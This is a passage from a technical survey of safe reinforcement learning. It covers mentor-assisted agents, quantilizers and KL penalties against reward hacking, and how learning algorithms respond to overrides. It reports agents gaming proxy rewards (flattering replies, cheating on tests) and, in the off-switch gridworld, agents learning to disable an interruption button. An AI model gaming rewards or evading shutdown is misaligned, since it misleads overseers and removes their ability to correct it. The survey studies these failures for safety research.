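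Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and L is 1. The assumption about similar inputs then limits the average risk that a wrong action causes catastrophe to 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, which cover about 900,000 rounds. About half its guesses are wrong, so it takes a wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. The risks in those rounds add up to 11.25, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

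### When the rate of asking can fall

The mentor in this proof follows a rule with no pattern that an agent could learn. Real mentors are often more predictable. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a certain distance, and the agent knows this but not the distance. If the mentor brakes at 4 metres and not at 6, the agent knows what to do at every distance outside that range.

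Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can succeed if it knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. For policies that choose between two actions, this is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of choices. The braking rules have a VC dimension of 1. For example, no rule brakes at 5 metres but not at 3.

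A finite VC dimension is enough for the proof if the inputs are not too concentrated in a small region. If an adversary can pick each input exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on an ideal learner. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension when distance can take any value, because the adversary can keep choosing distances closer to the threshold.

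The algorithm combines a standard learner with a test for unfamiliar inputs.

1. The agent gives a weight to each candidate policy. At random times it asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. In each round it picks a candidate at random according to the weights, and that candidate proposes an action.
3. The agent checks whether it has a stored example of a similar input for which the mentor chose the same action.
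4. If it has one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits the harm each mistake can do. As T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks fall to zero.

### Earning reward without a second chance

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be useless. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in MDPs where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each chooses its own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses from then on.

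The agent's average regret per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both provably fall to zero, even with infinitely many states. The algorithm is nearly the same as before. It needs no information about rewards, because it learns only from the mentor's answers.

The proof splits the regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and the loss from visiting worse states than the mentor would. The algorithm avoids catastrophe however catastrophe is defined, so the proof bounds the second loss by defining a catastrophe as a move to a state that the mentor would probably have avoided. The agent's path therefore has to stay statistically close to the mentor's. The total regret is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. Since that regret shrinks towards zero, the total grows more slowly than T.

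How fast the rate of asking falls depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. The table shows the share of a million rounds in which the agent would ask, calculated from the exponents in the two papers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Features (n) | Avoiding catastrophe, 2024 | Earning reward, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten features, the agent in the 2025 paper would need about 10²² rounds before its rate of asking questions fell to 10%. It asks so often because it needs an example near almost every situation, and the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

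The guarantee also assumes that the agent observes the full state and knows a suitable set of policies that includes the mentor's. The states it meets must satisfy the same conditions as the inputs in the earlier paper, and taking the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to similar next states. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can measure perfectly how far a new situation is from its stored examples. If it mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, it acts when it should have asked. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem in machine learning.

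The agent's performance approaches the mentor's, which may be far from optimal. If the mentor never crosses a safe bridge, the agent has no reason to cross it either. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy proved a stronger result for agents that start with a finite list of hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, the agent's reward can approach the optimum even if the mentor's does not, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

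## Keeping a policy close to a trusted one

An agent that asks a mentor for help ends up behaving roughly as the mentor would. Designers can also aim for this directly by limiting how far a policy may move from behaviour they already trust. They do this mainly because the reward they can measure is only a stand-in for what they want.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

A proxy reward, which stands in for the real goal, can be reliable for ordinary behaviour but misleading for extreme behaviour. For example, the traffic agent of Laidlaw and colleagues raised average speed by using the few cars it controlled to block the on-ramps. Cars already on the highway then moved freely, while drivers on the ramps were stuck there indefinitely.

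Language models can go wrong in the same way. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues did this for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

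A restriction can therefore raise the true reward if it stops the agent before the fall begins.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that optimises only up to a point, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. The designer supplies a fraction q and a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected proxy reward, keeps the best ones until their trusted probabilities add up to q, and picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to its trusted probability. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

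Keeping a policy close to a trusted one limits harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let p(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and let c(a) be the expected harm of that action, which is never negative.

1. The kept actions have a total trusted probability of q, so the quantilizer takes each of them with probability p(a)/q. It never takes the others. (If an action straddles the cut-off, its probability is lower than p(a)/q.)
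2. No action's probability is therefore more than 1/q times its trusted probability.
3. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. It reaches 0.01 only if all the harm comes from the top tenth of actions.

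No rule with the same guarantee earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer. Let p(a) be the trusted policy's probability of taking action a. All the harm might come from a single action, so a rule can guarantee at most 1/q times the trusted policy's expected harm only if it keeps each action's probability at or below p(a)/q. The quantilizer gives the actions with the highest proxy reward exactly this maximum probability.

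The choice of q depends on how much hidden harm the designer expects. Suppose the proxy rewards of trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the trusted distribution has an expected hidden harm of 0.05. The top fraction q has an average proxy reward of 10 − 5q, so the guaranteed true reward is 10 − 5q − 0.05/q. This is 9 for q = 0.1, but 4.95 for q = 1 or q = 0.01.

The calculation assumes that the proxy only overstates an action's worth. The blog post *when to use quantilization* points out that the best method depends on this assumption. If no action can be worse than the proxy suggests by more than a fixed amount, the agent might as well maximise. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. For example, a trader's large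 gains and losses may roughly cancel out, but a quantilizer could multiply the losses by ten without keeping the gains.

### The bound over many steps

Suppose an agent quantilizes each of 100 independent decisions with q = 0.1. If each decision causes its own harm, the harms add up, and the agent's total expected harm is still at most 10 times the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy's total is 0.1, the agent's is at most 1.

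The factor grows if the harm comes from a combination of actions. The agent can make each action up to ten times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, so it can make a sequence of three up to 1,000 times as likely. If the trusted policy has a 0.001 probability of carrying out a harmful sequence of three actions, the bound rises to 1 and no longer limits how likely the agent is to carry out that sequence.

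The agent can keep the factor at 10 by picking from the top tenth of whole plans, but it then gains much less than by quantilizing each decision separately. If the reward of each decision follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth averages about 1.75 above the mean, so quantilizing 100 decisions separately gains about 175 in total. The total reward of a plan has a standard deviation of only 10, so picking from the top tenth of plans gains about 17.5.

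### The Kullback-Leibler penalty

Language-model developers have mostly used a penalty instead, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. CPO uses this measure to limit the size of each update, but here it measures the distance from a fixed trusted policy, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this distance, where the designer chooses β. For a language model, a is a whole response, and π₀ is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how programs apply the formula token by token, adding the reward at the end of the response and subtracting β times the logarithm of the probability ratio at each token. Not all developers still include the penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning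 from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models trained without it.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to derive a simple formula for the best policy under the penalty.

1. The program maximises Σ π(a) · r(a) − β Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where r(a) is the reward and the probabilities π(a) must add up to 1.
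2. Let λ be the multiplier for that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives r(a) − β · [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1] + λ = 0.
3. Rearranging gives log π(a) = log π₀(a) + r(a)/β + a constant that is the same for every action.
4. So π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The objective is concave, so this is the maximum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the trusted policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

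Suppose a customer-service model can give a brief answer, a thorough answer, or a flattering reply that ignores the question. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 5.

| β | Brief | Thorough | Flattering | Proxy reward | True reward | Distance in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 58.3% | 41.1% | 0.6% | 1.44 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
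| 1 | 44.7% | 51.9% | 3.5% | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 37.5% | 50.6% | 3.40 | 0.87 | 3.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 4.99 | 0.00 | 6.88 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward, which the designer does not see, peaks near β = 1 and then collapses.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give the thorough answer 99% of the time and the flattering reply 1% of the time. Its true reward would be 1.98, compared with about 1.49 for the KL penalty at the best β. The quantilizer does better because it can make the flattering reply at most ten times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, while the KL penalty sets no such limit. But if the trusted policy flattered customers 10% of the time, the same quantilizer would always flatter them.

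### How much distance a reward model can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the penalty with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. At a given distance from the initial model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so stopping training early at the same distance would have worked as well in that experiment. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found no benefit when it trained Llama-3.1-8B against a flawed judge with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Exploitation, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight.

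The right distance depends on how good the reward model is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as picking the best response from a large random pool. Always picking the best of n responses takes a distance of about log n. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n is about σ√(2 log n) above average, so a policy at distance K can gain about σ√(2K). But the reward model has learned from a limited number of human comparisons, M, and cannot rank responses that resemble nothing in its data. The gain is therefore at most

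σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving further than 8.7 nats cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as much data supports only another 2.3 nats and raises the ceiling by 12%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

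This model assumes that rewards are normally distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a useless response has a probability of one in a million under the trusted policy and mistakenly receives a reward of 10,000. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time gains 100 in average reward but moves only 0.08 nats from the trusted policy. With light-tailed errors this cannot happen, and loosening the penalty leads to ever higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

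### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

A base language model predicts what people would write, so a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to what people would actually write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference matters more as agents become more capable.

Suppose a person never takes some action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a probability of 0.01. An agent that matches the imitator, taking the action 1% of the time, is at distance zero from the imitator but at an infinite distance from the person. The imitator is still good, since the person's distance from it is only 0.01.

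Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any model of the person. A second model behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward as effectively as possible.
2. No past data can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
3. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second model has about a millionth of the first one's weight.
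4. Once the event happens, the agent can therefore follow the reward-seeking model at a total cost of about log(2²⁰) = 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly.

One experiment tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. Its total distance from the base model could be at most 10 or 20 nats per chat of up to 256 tokens. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the agents learned to say nothing, which led the student to do the same. The first few silences accounted for most of the distance, and further silence added almost none. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's transcripts above those of the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons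 and above those of the 20-nat agents in 88.7%.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token, because a limit of 20 nats looks strict when expressed as less than 0.08 nats per token. The experiment confirms that a model can adopt a simple, unhuman habit with little KL divergence, but not that highly rewarded strategies in general are simple enough for this to hold. Real models are also far from the ideal imitator in the theorem.

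Limiting total variation distance instead makes things worse, because it depends on how much probability moves between actions, not on which actions gain it. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent optimizing a flawed reward under this limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal under that reward, even when the trusted policy is perfect.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, it gets 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent that stays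 within a given distance of the imitator also stays within that distance of the person. The agent needs less help over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman agent achieves.

### Measuring distance by the states visited

Laidlaw and colleagues object to comparing action probabilities at all when an agent acts over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy reward included the price of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, so the two policies' action probabilities were close. But the small differences accumulated until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, detects this drift.

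They also replace KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If x and x₀ are the shares of time that the new and the trusted policy spend on each state-action pair, then

χ² = Σ x² / x₀ − 1

The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Suppose the new policy spends 1% of its time on something the trusted policy does 0.1% of the time. That adds 0.023 to the KL divergence and 0.1 to χ². If the trusted policy does it only one millionth of the time, the KL term rises fourfold to 0.092, while the χ² term rises 1,000-fold to 100.

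This choice allows a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the trusted policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. If the new policy does nothing that the trusted policy never does,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

When the proxy reward's correlation with the true reward is r = 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1.2, the guarantee depends on √χ², which measures how far the policy has moved from the trusted one. If √χ² is 1.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.375. If it is 2.5, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure based on action probabilities can support a guarantee like this.

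In their experiments, they trained five agents for each setting. The table shows the median true reward with the best penalty weight.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.4 |
| Trusted policy itself | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| KL on action probabilities | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
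| χ² on occupancy | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the action penalty achieved almost nothing beyond that in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent for a language model that gives single responses, but the choice between them should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. In the single-response test, the χ² penalty scored 16.9 and the KL penalty 16.8, compared with 16.4 for the trusted policy and 9.2 without a penalty.

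These results are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best penalty weight required the true reward, which a designer does not have. Occupancy also has no simple formula in large problems, so a second neural network has to estimate it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network received too little training in the original method, and that some agents still entered situations the trusted policy never reached. Training the network more reduced this. Liu and colleagues also trained agents against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which improved worst-case results, but they have no principled way to choose the correlation.

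### Rare actions and inherited faults

An action mask rules an action out completely, but a KL penalty usually only discourages it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a language model usually gives every token some probability, so a large enough reward can make almost any response likely. The penalty rules out an action only if the trusted policy never takes it, because taking it would then make the KL divergence infinite. A designer can therefore first mask specific intolerable actions in the trusted policy, then use the penalty against harms that nobody has listed.

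The formula for the best policy also shows why staying close to a trusted policy preserves that policy's faults. If two responses have the same reward, the exponential multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so their ratio is the same as in the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted model solves a programming task honestly 30% of the time, cheats in a way that passes the tests 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. If honest solutions and cheats get the same reward for passing the tests, the best policy at any β is still three times as likely to solve the task honestly as to cheat.

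*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where a strong penalty for moving away from the base model did harm. Training without a strong penalty had reduced cheating below the level implied by the base model. Raising the penalty's strength, β, to 0.3 brought cheating back up to that level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other runs, training without a penalty made the model cheat every time, so the base model's mixture of cheating and not cheating would have been an improvement.

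## How learning agents respond when their actions are overridden

A penalty for leaving a trusted policy is part of the agent's objective, but an override comes from outside, and a learning agent may or may not take it into account. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a higher reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A robot that learns from the lost reward may begin to stay indoors, even though its owner still wants the boxes from outside.

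If an override is permanent, the agent gets more reward when it takes the override into account in its planning. But people who press a stop button usually don't want the agent to learn to avoid the button. Whether an agent learns to change its behavior in response to overrides depends mostly on its learning algorithm.

### Modified-action MDPs

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define a model that covers both cases. A modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is simply π(a | s). For a restricted action set it is

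P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) if a is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where Z(s) is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions. This is an action mask applied from outside the agent. A shield with a different replacement rule has a different P_A, and so does a worn motor that sometimes fails to respond. The function can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a neural network before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds a clarification: the agent observes the state when it decides, but not the modification.

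### The term that makes the difference

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and action. After every step, the program moves the estimate for the executed action a little way towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

The reward and the next state result from the executed action, whoever chose it. The algorithms differ only in how they estimate the value of the next state, s′. Sarsa uses its estimate for the agent's next action, but "next action" is ambiguous if an override can replace the one the agent chose. Langlois and Everitt therefore define two versions of Sarsa.

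| Algorithm | Estimated value of the next state |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions |
| Virtual Sarsa | Q(s′, a′) for an action drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q(s′, a′) for the action the agent actually executes |

Suppose the delivery robot first chooses between a canal path, which earns 7 and ends the trip, and a main road, which earns nothing itself but leads to a junction. There the robot can choose a fast route that earns 10 or a slow route that earns 6. Whenever it chooses the fast route, its owner switches it to the slow one with probability 0.8. All three algorithms learn from the executed actions that the fast route is worth 10 and the slow route 6, so they all choose the fast route at the junction, but they don't all learn the same value for the main road.

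- Q-learning takes the maximum, 10, and values the main road at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot takes the main road.
- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the robot's policy, which has settled on fast, so it also arrives at 9.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the routes the robot really took, which average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. It values the main road at 6.12, so the robot takes the canal path.

As long as the owner keeps intervening, the first two robots earn 6.12 a trip when they could have earned 7. If the owner stops, they immediately earn 9, while the third robot is still on the canal path.

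Langlois and Everitt prove that this pattern is general. The Q-learning target does not include P_A, so an override changes which actions the agent gets data about, but not what it learns from each one. The only table consistent with its own targets is therefore the table of optimal action values for the MDP without the override. Each update shrinks the expected error by a factor of at least γ, apart from noise that averages out, so the estimates converge to that table if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. The same holds for Virtual Sarsa if its policy also settles on the actions with the highest estimates.

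Empirical Sarsa converges to the values of acting under the override, but only if a consistent solution exists. Langlois and Everitt give a case where none does. Action 1 earns 2, action 2 loses 2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. An override replaces action 3 with action 2 only when the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1. At any lower probability, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the algorithm keeps making it more likely. Once the probability reaches 1, the value of action 3 falls to −0.8 and the algorithm stops choosing it.

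### Maximising reward directly

Evolution strategies try many variations of a whole policy and favour those that collect the most reward. They never estimate the value of a single action, and each policy's score includes every effect of the override on its reward. The highest-scoring policy is by definition the best policy under the override.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but values the current action as if nobody will override it, whereas a direct reward maximiser accounts for both. Suppose that in 80% of the cases where the robot chooses the fast route, the owner sends it home with no reward instead of switching it to the slow route. Empirical Sarsa still compares 10 for fast with 6 for slow, so it chooses fast and earns an average of 2. A direct reward maximiser chooses slow and earns 6.

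According to Langlois and Everitt, learning algorithms differ in whether they give an agent an incentive to avoid being overridden. Empirical Sarsa can favour policies that steer towards states with fewer overrides, for example by hiding from a supervisor. Direct reward maximisation can favour these policies too, as well as policies that avoid triggering an override in the current state. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa give the agent neither incentive.

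### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows the effects of these differences in two small grid worlds. In Off-Switch, the agent's route to its goal passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can walk around a flask of whisky or drink it for a reward of 5. Drinking makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, so it takes much longer to reach gold worth 50.

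Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as a designer would want in both worlds. In each world, something replaces the agent's later actions, and the learning rule cannot distinguish a supervisor's interruption from damage to the agent. An algorithm that leaves overrides out of its estimates values the corridor as if the agent will always get through, so the detour to the button appears to waste steps. It also values the whisky as if the agent could drink it and then walk straight to the gold. If the estimates include overrides, the button is worth the detour and the whisky is no longer worth drinking.

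A designer can handle both the whisky and the off switch correctly by having the program record their overrides differently. For the whisky, the program would record the action the agent chose instead of the one it executed, which makes the override part of how the environment responds to that choice. A Q-learning agent would then learn that choosing "right" while drunk often takes it somewhere else, and would avoid the whisky. For the off switch, the program would keep recording the executed action. This works only if the override depends solely on the state and the policy's action probabilities in that state. The designer also has to know beforehand which overrides are damage, which is easy for a labelled flask but not for a motor that wears out in an unexpected way.

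Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to off-policy learning, in which an algorithm learns about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy and ordinary Sarsa is not. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still leaves the off switch alone, so how an algorithm's update values the next state is a better predictor of its behavior. Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms under simulated oversight, and the algorithms again differed in how far they adapted to the supervisor.

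### The earlier result on interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved part of this for interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property. Standard Sarsa lacks it but gains it if its updates use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, which essentially makes it Virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt extend the result to overrides that depend on the policy in any way. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several learners, each with its own interruptions.

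Orseau and Armstrong also prove that safe interruptibility isn't limited to simple agents. It can extend to an idealised learner, far too demanding for any computer, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a program could simulate. They leave scheduled interruptions for later work. An agent that its owner switches off at 2 a.m. every night should not resist, but it shouldn't be completely indifferent to the shutdown either, because it should finish or secure its work first.

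### What the proofs leave out

The convergence theorems require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent ban breaks this condition because the agent never executes the banned action, so its estimate of that action's value stays at the initial value. If the owner always blocks the fast route and the robot's initial estimate for it is 20, the robot, using Q-learning, values the main road at 18 and takes it every day. If the initial estimate is 0, the robot values the main road at 5.4 and takes the canal path.

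If a ban is known and permanent, the remedy is to take the maximum over the allowed actions only. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this for Q-learning with a mask. The main road is then worth 5.4 whatever the initial estimate. This is the Bellman equation for a restricted action set, so the robot plans around the ban.

Orseau and Armstrong meet the condition by letting some interruptions fail. In one version of their scheme, a button press at step t works with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable, but the agent then learns more slowly about the actions that interruptions usually prevent.

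The theorems also assume a separate table entry for every state and action, which is possible only in tiny problems. Langlois and Everitt trained their agents for at least 10 million steps even on a whisky grid of eight cells.

### Neural networks

How a neural network agent responds to an override can depend on details of its program. Leike and colleagues tested A2C, a policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, a neural version of Q-learning. A2C learned to disable the off switch and Rainbow did not, as the theory for table-based agents suggests. But Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the researchers changed the program to record the executed action. Rainbow also drank the whisky, while a version with Sarsa's update avoided it. When Rainbow's targets added up three steps of real rewards before using an estimate, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky too, because those rewards reflected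 the random actions that followed drinking it. Many engineers use such targets simply to speed up learning.

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, have no equally complete theory. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a choice between actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

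Engineers who train a policy-gradient agent behind a safety filter usually want it to adapt to the filter. For on-policy methods, Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the proposed action, since the executed action may not come from the current policy. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that a small drone trained with PPO but without a filter flew badly when they added one, because the policy had not learned how the filter would respond. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *FAITH* (2026) uses the same approach with a learned filter and adds no safety term to the task reward. But if the agent can reach the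 filter's off switch, the same adaptation gives it a reason to turn the filter off, as A2C did.

The alternative is to exclude overridden steps from the policy's update. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that the policy then learns nothing from those steps, so it can remain unreliable in the states that often trigger an override.

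An override can also disturb an agent without teaching it anything. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained simulated drones to cross busy airspace using a network with memory, and excluded overridden steps from the policy's update. They compared matched flights with and without an override lasting one or two seconds. In 15% of pairs, the drone crashed after regaining control but did not crash in the flight without an override. This was partly because the override had filled the network's memory with the results of manoeuvres the policy had not chosen. Erasing the memory made the problem worse, because the drone also lost track of the traffic. Networks that received a signal when an override had replaced their last action, and processed it separately, cut the rate to 4–6%.

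Some methods instead train agents to avoid interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that this is enough only if the interventions provide a lot of information about the task. If an expert stops every action except the best one, an agent can avoid interventions only by acting optimally. But in their example, the supervisor stops a simulated lander only when it descends too fast near the ground, and an agent trained purely to avoid this learned never to land. When they added a penalty for moving away from an earlier, imperfect policy, the lander completed its task. They prove that, in the limit of a weak penalty, the agent solves an MDP restricted to behaviour that never triggers an intervention, with the logarithm of the earlier policy's action probabilities as its reward. The method therefore relies on the earlier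 policy for information that the interventions don't provide, such as that a lander should land.
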